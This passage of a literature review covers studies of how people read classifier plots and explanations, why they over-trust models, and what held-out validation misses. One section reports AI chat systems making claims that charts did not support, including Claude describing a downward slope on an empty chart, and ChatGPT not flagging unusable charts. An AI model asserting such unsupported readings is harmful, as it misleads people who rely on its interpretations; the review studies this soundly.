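A plot can help someone check or choose a classifier only if they read it correctly. Researchers have tested this mainly for error displays and explanations of predictions, and much less for reliability diagrams and feature-effect curves.

### The public and the confusion matrix

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) first studied what makes confusion matrices hard to understand for people without technical training. They interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 online workers, using a standard confusion matrix for an algorithm that predicts which defendants will reoffend. The main obstacle was vocabulary, as all seven interviewees and 98% of the survey respondents had trouble with terms such as "false positive". One interviewee knew what a positive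 result from a doctor means, but couldn't tell whether "positive" here meant "high risk" or "reoffended".

The table's layout also caused problems. In the survey, 54% didn't know which direction to read it in, and 45% confused a whole group with part of it. For example, when asked how many defendants were labelled high risk and reoffended, one interviewee added up everyone labelled high risk.

For the main experiment, Shen and colleagues recruited 483 other online workers who had never come across a confusion matrix, and showed each one of five displays. The first was the standard matrix. The second was the same matrix with labels taken from the case, such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended". The other three kept these plain labels but rearranged the counts as a bar chart, a tree diagram or a flow chart. Participants then answered 11 questions about two groups of defendants. Four questions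 asked for a count, four asked for a comparison or a percentage, and three asked how the algorithm would treat a new defendant.

| Display | Counts (of 4) | Comparisons (of 4) | New defendants (of 3) | Total (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 2.75 | 2.63 | 1.27 | 6.65 |
| Matrix with plain labels | 3.58 | 2.86 | 1.74 | 8.18 |
| Tree diagram | 3.51 | 2.89 | 1.80 | 8.20 |
| Bar chart | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.02 | 8.57 |
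| Flow chart | 3.68 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 8.91 |

People answered 60% of the questions correctly with the standard matrix. Changing only the labels raised this to 74%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). People also found the relabelled matrix much easier to understand, rating it 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 for the standard one.

However, the labels made no significant difference on the comparison questions. One of these questions asked for the false positive rate and another for one minus precision, both in everyday words. Plain labels may not be enough to help readers distinguish the two measures.

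The flow chart added another 0.73 correct answers, but the evidence for this gain is weaker. The p-value is about 0.03, and because the team compared three new layouts with the relabelled matrix, a Bonferroni correction would require a value below 0.017. On average, people rated the flow chart slightly lower for ease than the relabelled matrix, though the difference could be due to chance. Shen and colleagues suggest that the layout was unfamiliar.

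The simplest change, rewording the labels, therefore has the best support. A university that shows tutors a confusion matrix should write "flagged but finished" instead of "false positive". Shen and colleagues tested only one subject, two classes and static displays, so it is less certain that the flow chart would help elsewhere.

### Expertise and the direction of errors

People with technical training run into some of the same difficulties. In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman interviewed 18 people while they answered 15 questions about invented data. Six worked in machine learning, six in mathematics but not machine learning, and six in neither. Within each group, two people used ROC curves, two used confusion matrices, and two used Classee, the team's own bar chart. For two classes, Classee stacks the counts of cases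 the classifier labelled positive above a zero line and those it labelled negative below it, with colour showing the true class.

Twelve of the 18 people, including some of the machine-learning experts, had difficulty with the terms for the four outcomes. Ten confused the direction of errors, for example by mistaking false positives for false negatives. Five of the six people with confusion matrices made that mistake because they lost track of whether the rows or the columns stood for the true classes. In the matrix for several classes, the rows and columns had the same class names.

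Five of the six participants who used the ROC curve had to look up the formulas for the two rates repeatedly. Some mistook the true positive rate for precision, since "positive" seemed to refer to the cases that the classifier had labelled positive. A ROC curve doesn't show the number of cases in each class or, with several classes, which class the classifier assigned the misclassified cases to. Some participants didn't notice that one question was impossible to answer without that information.

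People also struggled to connect the terms with real situations. The first three questions asked which threshold produced the most false positives, the most false negatives and the fewest errors overall. The next three described situations such as cancer detection. The data and the correct thresholds were the same, but participants had to work out which error was a false positive and which was a false negative. A tutor who has memorised the definition of a false negative could likewise be unsure whether it means a missed dropout or a wasted appointment.

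When there were several classes, people using Classee rarely gave wrong answers once they were used to it, but wrong answers remained common with the other two displays. This is weak evidence that Classee is better, because only six people used each display, and Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues say their results do not generalise. They also concede that the colour shading in their confusion table was not ideal, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the number, because the much larger survey by Shen and colleagues found the same two problems, terminology and direction.

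Familiarity also affects which display people prefer. After the experiment, participants saw the displays they had not used, and most preferred Classee. But the four machine-learning experts who had worked with a ROC curve or a confusion matrix preferred the display they knew, or wanted a confusion matrix and Classee together.

### New tools for practitioners

A confusion matrix can also be a poor choice for trained readers, at least when there are more than two classes. The practitioners whom Ren and colleagues tested did better with Squares than with a confusion matrix.

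In a small study, Doknic and colleagues compared MLMC, the tool for classifiers that can give a case several labels, with a spreadsheet containing a confusion matrix for each classifier, and found a very large difference. Six master's students and doctoral candidates used both to answer five questions about five classifiers of sound recordings. Half started with MLMC and the rest with the spreadsheet.

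| | Spreadsheet | MLMC |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answers | 19 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Average time for all five questions | 23 minutes | 2 minutes 49 seconds |

Every participant was 3 to 15 times faster with MLMC. Six people are enough to show a gap this wide, but the comparison favored MLMC. Each matrix had 80 rows and 80 columns, one for every combination of labels, so the errors for a single label were scattered across the table. One question was which label had the most errors relative to its frequency. MLMC displays a bar for each label, but with the spreadsheet participants had to regroup the cells and calculate, and only two of the six gave the expected answer. Another question was which classifier was most similar to a given one, and MLMC's similarity grid shows this directly.

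The study therefore shows that people answer questions better with a display designed for those questions. It gives little evidence of how well they would read an ordinary confusion matrix with two or three classes. One participant, who knew classifiers well, answered all five questions correctly from the spreadsheet and made the only mistake with MLMC, after overlooking the similarity grid.

### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

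People can read the values in a plot correctly and still conclude too much from them. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people misread values and whether they concluded too much. The participants were 200 online workers in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models predicted a person's risk of a disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, including a decision surface, which maps how the prediction for one person changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed. A decision surface is in effect an individual curve for two features, so the experiment comes close to testing how people read feature-effect plots.

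For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to tell whether the first statement was true, but not the second. With the decision surface, the first might be that raising this person's glucose to 135 would change the prediction from low risk to high risk, which participants can check on the map. The second might be that BMI and glucose influence this person's result more than any other feature, which the map can't show because it leaves out the other five features.

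| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct on the first statement | Correct on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | Map of one person's prediction over two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | Bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | Sentence giving a small change that would alter one person's prediction | 53% | 39% |
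| Model architecture | The decision tree or regression formula itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The three approximate figures follow from the team's regression coefficients and the 39% for counterfactuals.)

With three of the four explanations, people were right about the second statement less than a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing among the three answers. Most of them drew a conclusion that the explanation couldn't support. People who understood the first kind of statement well were no better than others at recognising the second kind.

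Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations to understand are also the most misleading. The averages fit this, since the two explanations that scored best on the first statement scored worst on the second. But on the second statement, only the counterfactual did significantly better than the others, while the decision surface and feature importance did not differ significantly from the model architecture, which was the hardest to understand.

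The statements also differed between explanations, so their content may matter as much as the format. One statement about feature importance was that a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The bar chart doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, but many people would agree with the statement from general knowledge, without having misread the chart. Participants may also have expected a survey question to have a definite answer. "Cannot infer" was correct for half of their eight questions, but they chose it less than twice on average.

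People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had concluded more than an explanation supported. When an explanation was enough to tell whether a statement was true, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't, for all four kinds of explanation. When it wasn't enough, people who drew a conclusion anyway were more confident than those who drew none. This second difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture, but not for the decision surface or the counterfactual. Model architecture was also one of the explanations that people rated hard to understand, so overconfidence does not seem to come simply from an explanation being easy.

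### Reliability diagrams and partial dependence plots

Direct tests of how people read reliability diagrams seem to be rare. Xenopoulos and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had worked a lot on measuring calibration but little on visualising it. Their only evidence of how people read the diagrams comes from the four experts who tried their tool.

There is little more evidence on how well people read partial dependence plots. The 11 researchers who tried the steerable version rated how easy the plots were, but those ratings don't show whether they read them correctly. *How Much Can We See?* (2019) mentions no known research on how well people can combine information from more than two partial dependence plots. It proposes measuring how closely the partial dependence function reproduces the model's predictions instead. *VINE* (2019) likewise evaluates displays by how much information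 they contain, and leaves tests with data scientists to later work. Such measures give an upper limit on what a reader could learn about the model from a plot, but a reader may learn much less or come away with a false belief.

Some advice is based on expert opinion. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends placing a histogram of the data next to the partial dependence curve, so that health professionals can judge where the curve is reliable. One person consulted for the paper expected this to reveal "areas where I might have less trust". Two others warned that people who know little about AI may not understand how the histogram relates to the curve. An experiment could show which happens more often.

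Research on ordinary charts gives the warning some support. *Do You See What I See?* (2024), a qualitative study of line graphs, bar graphs and scatterplots, found that what people take from a chart often differs from its stated purpose. A partial dependence plot looks like any other line graph, so a reader who doesn't know how the analyst made it could easily mistake a curve of dropout risk against age for the actual dropout rate at each age.

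The design used by Xuan and colleagues would suit both kinds of plot. A study could show readers a reliability diagram in which six of ten students with a mean score of 0.75 drop out, and ask them to judge the statement that the classifier's scores are too high. It could also show them the flat curve for the timetable, with the statement that the timetable makes no difference to any student. The right answer in both cases is "cannot infer".

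### AI systems as chart readers

A tutor who is unsure how to read a plot can now ask an AI system. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that how well AI models read images of charts varies substantially with the model, chart type and task. The models sometimes extract wrong values, misidentify patterns, or draw unsupported conclusions from parts of a chart they have identified correctly. They are less reliable when axes are truncated or inverted, and they may answer from what they learned in training instead of from the chart.

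Relying on training in this way would be especially harmful with diagnostic plots, because analysts draw them partly to find what nobody expected. Medical texts link high glucose to diabetes, so a model that relies on them might describe the curve from the diabetes-risk classifier as rising and leave out the dip at the average value, which is the one feature the analyst needed to see.

Lee and colleagues also studied beginners who depend on such a system. Twenty people with no training or professional experience in data analysis used ChatGPT to make and interpret charts about films or cars, in 60 sessions. The researchers judged 22 of the 178 charts unusable and another 20 barely usable. ChatGPT did not identify any of these 42 as faulty, though it offered optional improvements for 30. The researchers also found problems in its interpretation of 33 charts, such as claims that the chart didn't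 support.

The participants wrote down three to five findings in each session. Across all sessions, 11 findings, or about 5%, were factually wrong. The participants made these errors by misreading the charts, not by copying ChatGPT's text, and ten of the errors came from charts with design problems. An AI system can therefore mislead a beginner even if all its text is true.

Eight participants expressed doubts about ChatGPT, but the researchers counted only three attempts to verify data in all 60 sessions. Two participants received almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other without making the choice clear. It could also choose the number of bins in a reliability diagram without making that clear, and that choice can change the conclusion too.

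Lee and colleagues also gave the 60 opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither produced an unusable chart, and their charts had fewer design flaws on average (0.7 for Gemini and 1.1 for Claude, against 2.5 for ChatGPT). In the systems' interpretations, however, the researchers counted four statements from Gemini and 13 from Claude that the chart could not support. In one response, Claude described "the strong downward slope you see" between horsepower and fuel economy, although the chart was empty. More powerful cars do tend to use more fuel, but the chart did not show this.

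These systems had the data as well as the charts, so the study doesn't show how well they read charts from the image alone. It also used each company's default model, and stronger models may make fewer mistakes. None of the charts was a classifier diagnostic, and no participant was older than 30.

Lee and colleagues recommend that such systems point to the marks and values in a chart that support each claim, so that people can check it. For a reliability diagram, this would mean showing how many cases each point represents. But a tutor would still have to judge whether there are enough cases.

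## Do the plots improve judgements about a model?

Someone can read a plot correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about whether to trust the classifier. To study such judgements, researchers have planted faults in models, mixed wrong predictions with right ones, and compared people who saw an explanation with people who didn't. In some studies the plots helped people recognise a faulty model. In others they made people more confident but no more accurate, or more willing to accept a model they should have rejected.

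### Six planted problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what tends to go wrong in their work, then built those problems into an exercise for eleven data scientists. Each participant received 1994 US census records and a classifier that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six people had a generalised additive model with its component plots, and five had a set of decision trees with SHAP dependence plots. Everyone also had charts showing which features mattered most, overall and for single predictions.

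| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in missing values | For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38, so predictions spiked there | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate values | 1 |
| Redundant features | Two features recorded the same education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in four broad bands | 3 |
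| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Too few cases | A question asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average. Most recognised the last two, which hardly require a plot. The other four were faults in the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 possible cases, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests.

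The spike at 38 is the same kind of fault as the dip at the average glucose value. Researchers caught the dip because they expected risk to rise steadily. One participant who saw the spike wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another found that group averages in the data agreed with the plot and concluded, "All's good!" But those averages came from the same altered records, so the comparison could not have revealed the fault.

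Despite these misses, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. This is over-trust, meaning more confidence in a model or a plot than the evidence warrants. The study shows that data scientists can overlook faults that a plot makes visible. It doesn't show whether they would have overlooked more without a plot, because nobody did the exercise that way.

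### Scrambled charts

Kaur and colleagues followed the exercise with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real charts of feature importance. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they didn't accept just any chart. But their ratings of whether the model was ready for deployment did not differ significantly from the other group's. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deployment, and few mentioned any suspicion about the data or the model. With about 100 people in each group, the survey would probably have detected a large difference in the deployment ratings but could have missed a small one.

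When Kaur and colleagues asked participants what the vertical axis of a component plot or SHAP dependence plot represented, 1.9% described it accurately and another 7.5% were partly accurate. Almost half did not understand the plot at all. Some thought the axis showed the model's prediction rather than the feature's contribution.

People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. The team calls the correlation between experience and lower confidence strong, but it is only −0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model. Experience therefore accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation in these ratings.

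Participants also read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots. This comparison needs some caution because three members of the team had helped to create the software behind the additive model, and the two sets of plots described different models. The team's involvement also makes it more credible that people over-trusted the additive model's plots too, since that finding does not favour their own software.

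### More views of the same prediction

Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) report a more favourable result in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*. They asked 30 people, mostly university students with some experience of machine learning, to check a random forest that predicts kidney injury in patients hospitalised with COVID-19. Each participant judged whether the model had classified each of 12 patients correctly, which it had for six of them.

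Participants saw three screens for each patient and could change their answer on each one. The first screen had a single bar chart that divided the patient's score into contributions from the features. The next two screens kept the earlier plots and added more.

| Screen | New plots | Correct answers | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bar chart of contributions | 52.2% | 23.1% |
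| 2 | Individual curve for the most important feature | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| 3 | SHAP values and another individual curve | 65.8% | 35.3% |

The rise of almost 14 percentage points between the first and third screens is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). But like the study of nine data modellers described earlier, this one had no control group. Everyone saw the screens in the same order, so by the third answer they had seen more plots and thought about the patient for longer. A control group could have looked at the first bar chart three times. If its accuracy had risen to 60%, only about six of the 14 points would have come from the extra plots. Nobody judged the patients without any plots either, so it is unclear whether the first chart helped.

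Part of the rise also came from a drop in "I don't know" answers, which Baniecki and colleagues counted as incorrect. These fell from 12.8% to 5.2% of answers. Among the other answers, accuracy rose from 60% to 69%.

The choice of patients probably helped too. Three experts looked at the full set of plots for 24 patients, and the study used the 12 on whom the experts agreed most. The model was wrong for half of these 12 patients but for only about 10% of patients overall, so someone who accepted every prediction would score 50% in the study and about 90% in the hospital. If participants were about equally good at recognising right and wrong predictions, a doctor who relied on their judgements in the hospital would make more mistakes than one who followed the model.

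The results for single patients show that more plots could also make people sure of a wrong answer. For one patient, 13 of the 30 participants marked their answer "definitely" on the second screen, but only two participants were right, so at least 11 were certain and wrong. After a third screen, only six were right.

### Plots that reveal bias

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) examined unfairness, a fault that people without technical training can recognise. They surveyed 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, about a model that uses age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend whether to approve a loan. On test data, the model recommended approval for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

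The team first compared six ways of explaining the model's decisions. Four showed directly how much each feature pushed a decision towards approval or refusal. People understood these much better than the other two, individual curves and a display of if-then rules, where they had to work this out for themselves. Individual curves also led people to perceive the least bias and trust the model most. However, the comprehension test put the curves at some disadvantage because it asked which feature mattered most, which they are not designed to show.

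Across all six displays, people who understood the model better trusted it less (a correlation of −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues explain this with a mediation analysis, which divides the relationship into two paths. On the indirect path, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying them gives

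0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63.

The direct path covers any link between comprehension and trust that does not pass through perceived bias. It was +0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that understanding reduces trust indirectly, by helping people notice that the model is biased.

The calculation assumes that nothing else affects both perceived bias and trust. Someone who dislikes computers making decisions about people might report more bias and less trust whatever the plot looks like. The team therefore ran three experiments in which one group saw a changed version of the display or the model. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

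| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual curves with the size and direction of each effect stated | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| A fairer model, shown with the same display | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| A display that makes bias harder to notice, with the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

These effects are mostly small. With a d of 0.20, a random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With a d of 0.44, the figure is 62%.

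People trusted the fairer model more in the second experiment, which is encouraging. In the third, however, changing only the display raised trust almost half as much as making the model fairer did, which is a reason for caution. The third experiment also supports the mediation argument, because comprehension hardly changed. But the display hid the bias by adding individual curves, and a display with more plots may raise trust for other reasons, such as looking thorough.

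The bias was also relatively easy to recognise, since sex appeared by name in the explanation. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex and age. The result may not hold for a fault like the spike at age 38, which looks suspicious only to someone with the right background knowledge.

### Visible workings and large mistakes

Showing people how a model works can also make them worse at correcting its mistakes, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw how much the model added to the price for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw only its prediction. In a linear model, these numbers carry the same information as a plot of each feature's effect,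 which would be a straight line.

The model added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model predicted far too high a price. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who could not. For ordinary apartments, seeing a simple model's workings helped people anticipate its predictions but did not lead them to follow those predictions more closely.

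Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload kept people who were busy with the model's details from noticing that the apartment was strange. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led to larger corrections and essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings.

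The third experiment had no such message, but participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model. Again, people who saw the model's workings corrected the mistake about as well as the others. Making their own estimate may have made them look at the apartment more carefully. It also gave them a number other than the model's to start from.

All participants were laypeople, and the experiments used only one kind of model and one subject area. The researchers themselves could see how much the model added per bathroom, so they knew how to construct an apartment that would fool it. A transparent model can therefore help someone looking for its weaknesses, even if the same details distract someone using it to judge one case after another.

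### Two trials from 2026

Few of these studies compared judgements made with and without an explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) did so with 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as financial transactions and loan applications, deciding whether each case was a risk. They usually saw a bar chart of SHAP values, and sometimes no explanation. The team tested eight versions of the chart, which differed in how they treat a feature whose value is unknown.

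None of the eight plots reliably improved accuracy. Three clearly raised confidence, increasing the odds that an analyst would report higher confidence by about 50% to 60%. Professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants after the team adjusted for differences between cases and people.

However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The best version multiplied the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 1.19, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If analysts were right 80% of the time without a chart, that interval corresponds to between 76% and 87% with one. The results are consistent with a useful gain or a small loss in accuracy, though the increase in confidence is better established.

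*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used a much worse model, which predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate because most candidates pass. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

The team randomly assigned 83 online participants to one of three displays. The simplest showed a candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that university computer scientists had developed the system. The next added figures on the model's performance. The fullest also included histograms comparing the candidate with the others, and the profiles and real exam results of three similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The researchers call such material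 "trust junk" because it makes a model seem trustworthy without helping anyone assess it.

Participants with the fullest display agreed with 83% of the predictions, compared with 70% for the other two groups, and were also more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. Their trust score averaged 25.3, against 16.8 for people with the simplest display. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the simplest display mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. No participant worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

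The evidence that the extra displays made the model seem fairer is weaker. Of the four questions about fairness and ethics, answers differed significantly only on the one about race (p = 0.035), and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Correll and colleagues also chose the content to be misleading, so the result shows what an unhelpful dashboard can do and may not hold for a typical one.

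### How over-trust arises

People can usually invent a reason for a pattern after they have seen it. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' survey thought the model was correct to give widowed people a higher chance of a high income, since they are more likely to inherit. Another found a sensible explanation for a scrambled chart. Experts who are shown a curve and asked whether it is plausible may therefore look for reasons to accept it. The university could reduce this risk by having tutors sketch the curve they expect for age or attendance before they see the classifier's.

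People can also rely on a tool's reputation instead of assessing the model, even though a popular tool will draw a correct plot of a faulty model. Some data scientists in the earlier exercise trusted the plots because the software was public and popular, and one reasoned that it "must be doing something right".

Showing people a lot of information can lead them to over-trust a model in at least two ways. They may miss the one detail that matters, as with the three bathrooms, or they may give up on checking and assume that a model shown in such detail is good. In the kidney-injury study, 15 of the 21 participants who commented on possible drawbacks of showing more explanations mentioned mental overload.

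People also make assumptions about what a display leaves out. The bar exam dashboard listed grades and other features that the model ignored, so participants could easily assume that it used them. Xuan and colleagues similarly found that most people draw conclusions that the explanation they are given cannot support.

Finally, people's own interests affect their trust. In the loan study, participants trusted the model much more when they expected it to approve them, or when they expected a refusal and agreed with it. This effect (d = 1.26) was far larger than that of any change to the display. It was not an experimental result, though, so trust may also have influenced what people expected.

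Several researchers explain over-trust with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A clear chart may encourage a quick judgement when the problem requires a slow one. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies measured how people were thinking.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in whether the display revealed the fault and whether viewers could recognise it.

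| Study | Participants | Could the display reveal the fault? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues, exercise | 11 data scientists | Yes, with knowledge of how the data were prepared | Most faults in the data missed, high confidence |
| Baniecki and colleagues | 30, mostly students | For some patients | Accuracy rose, but without a control group |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 818, mostly non-experts | Yes, sex appeared as an influential feature | Clearer displays raised perceived bias and lowered trust |
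| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 laypeople | Only indirectly | Smaller corrections of a large mistake, unless something drew attention to it |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | 37, including professional analysts | Not tested | No clear gain in accuracy, more confidence with some charts |
| Correll and colleagues | 83 online workers | No | More agreement and trust |

Displays reduced trust in a faulty model when they made an easily recognised fault more visible, and increased trust when they added information unrelated to the fault. The first loan experiment supports this most directly, because it changed how clearly the display stated each feature's effect while keeping the model the same. Comparing the studies gives weaker evidence, because they also differ in subject, participants and type of display.

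Technical expertise alone does not seem to be enough for people to spot problems with a model. Data scientists missed a visible spike, while people with little technical knowledge noticed a bias against women. Similarly, a tutor might see that a curve for attendance slopes the wrong way but not know that a spike at one age came from filled-in values.

A study that reports only trust or confidence can't establish that plots improve decisions. Scrambled charts lowered people's confidence in the census model but not their ratings of its readiness for deployment. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported more confidence in a simple model with visible workings than in a complex one with hidden workings, but followed both equally closely. The loan study measured trust with a questionnaire, so it doesn't show that people would have rejected the biased model if the decision had been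 theirs.

### Healthy scepticism as a goal

Research on visualising models has often aimed to increase trust, partly because early researchers assumed that people would be reluctant to use AI. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) argues that this aim is out of date because many people now rely on AI too much. It calls for visualisation research to support doubt as well as trust, without pushing people to reject useful models.

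Their main argument concerns motivation. An interactive tool helps only those who use it, but someone who already trusts a model has little reason to explore it. The team had built a system that predicts the results of cancer treatment and included a gallery of similar patients to explain each prediction. The doctors who helped to build the system liked the gallery, but other users ignored it. Marai and colleagues therefore propose displays that show a model's limits without waiting for a click:

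- where the training data are sparse or unbalanced
- examples of cases that the model gets wrong
- how uncertain a prediction is, and whether the model did worse on new data than on its training data
- whether performance is declining as the population changes.

One design from their earlier work puts a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon beside a treatment recommendation to show how much data supports it. A second prediction, calculated from the most similar patients, appears next to the model's prediction to make the doctor pause.

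The article sets out an agenda, and its evidence for over-reliance comes mainly from the researchers' own experience. Some of their examples are convincing, such as doctors who unconditionally trusted predictions that the team knew to be wrong. Others are not clearly over-reliance. For example, it may be reasonable for doctors to consult models that have performed well on patients from several medical centres.

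The experiments give the concern better support. Both data scientists and laypeople showed over-trust, and some charts made participants, including professional fraud analysts, more confident without reliably improving their decisions. The apartment experiments also support the proposed remedy, because a message that required no interaction led people to correct a large mistake. But the message appeared only for apartments the researchers had designed to fool the model. An automatic warning would sometimes appear when the prediction was right and fail to appear when it was wrong, and people might learn to ignore it.

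Other results suggest that some of the proposed displays could backfire. The bar exam dashboard presented correct information about the data and the model's performance, much as the agenda recommends, yet people trusted a discriminatory model more. A chart of the training data encourages healthy scepticism only if it shows the limitation that matters. For the bar exam model, a simple table of predictions by race and gender would have shown it. Each warning also adds information, and the amount of information may have caused people to overlook mistakes.

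Too much scepticism also leads to worse judgements. On ordinary apartments, people who had a model's help made better estimates than people without it, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. In the loan study, it was appropriate to trust the fairer model more.

The goal should therefore be to help people tell sound models from faulty ones. Suppose tutors review ten sound classifiers and ten faulty ones. With one display, they reject eight of the faulty classifiers and seven of the sound ones. With another, they reject seven faulty ones and two sound ones. The first display makes the tutors more sceptical, with 15 rejections against nine, but they judge only 11 of the 20 classifiers correctly, compared with 15 when they use the second.

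To measure this, a study has to include both sound and faulty models and ask people to accept or reject them. The second loan experiment came close, but it used one display for both models and asked people about their trust instead of asking them to decide. A study of the healthy-scepticism agenda could show each model with and without the proposed warnings, and count how often people reject the sound model as well as the faulty one.

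## What else is needed to show that a model is sound?

Tutors who read every plot correctly could still approve a classifier that fails in use, because plots of errors and calibration can look excellent even when the university's records are wrong or next year's students differ from those in the records. To notice these problems, someone has to know how the university collected the data and, often, test the classifier on new cases.

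### Faults that held-out data can't reveal

The labels may be wrong. Suppose the university counts every student whose registration lapses as a dropout, but 40 of the 200 recorded dropouts had moved to another university. The classifier has learned to predict who leaves for any reason, and the reliability diagram compares its scores with the same records. Of the students who score 0.75, three quarters leave, so their point lies on the diagonal. But if a fifth of the leavers at every score are transfers, only 60% of these students drop out. Random clerical errors tend instead to make a good classifier look worse. If a clerk mislabelled 5% of the held-out students, a perfect classifier would have a measured accuracy of 95%.

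Leakage occurs when a feature contains information about the outcome that won't be available when someone needs the prediction. Suppose the attendance figures cover the whole term instead of the first few weeks. Students who left in week five have no attendance after that, so the classifier easily identifies them in the held-out data. But the tutors want predictions in week three, before those later figures exist. The final diagnoses in the hospital admission model caused a similar problem. A feature-effect curve may show that a classifier depends heavily on one feature, but only someone who knows when the university recorded that feature can recognise a leak.

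The population may also change. Held-out students usually come from the same years and courses as the training students, so they can't show how well the classifier will do on, say, a new online course. The university can compare the new students' ages and attendance with those of earlier students, and a large difference is a warning that the classifier may do worse. But the university won't know the error rate for the new students until it knows which of them drop out.

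Finally, using the classifier can change the outcomes. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 220 students, of whom 140 would drop out without help. If appointments with tutors keep half of those 140 enrolled, precision falls from 64% to 32% and the calibration curve drops below the diagonal, even though the programme worked. A model fitted to that year's records could then rate such students as low-risk, much as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients.

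### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a sepsis model that had several of these problems. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The software company Epic Systems released the model in 2018. It gives hospital patients a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

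An external validation tests a model on people from a different place or time than those in its development data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) describes such a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which supplied none of the development data. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 843 of the patients with alerts, about 12%, had sepsis. An alert could have helped most for the 183 of them who had not received timely antibiotics.

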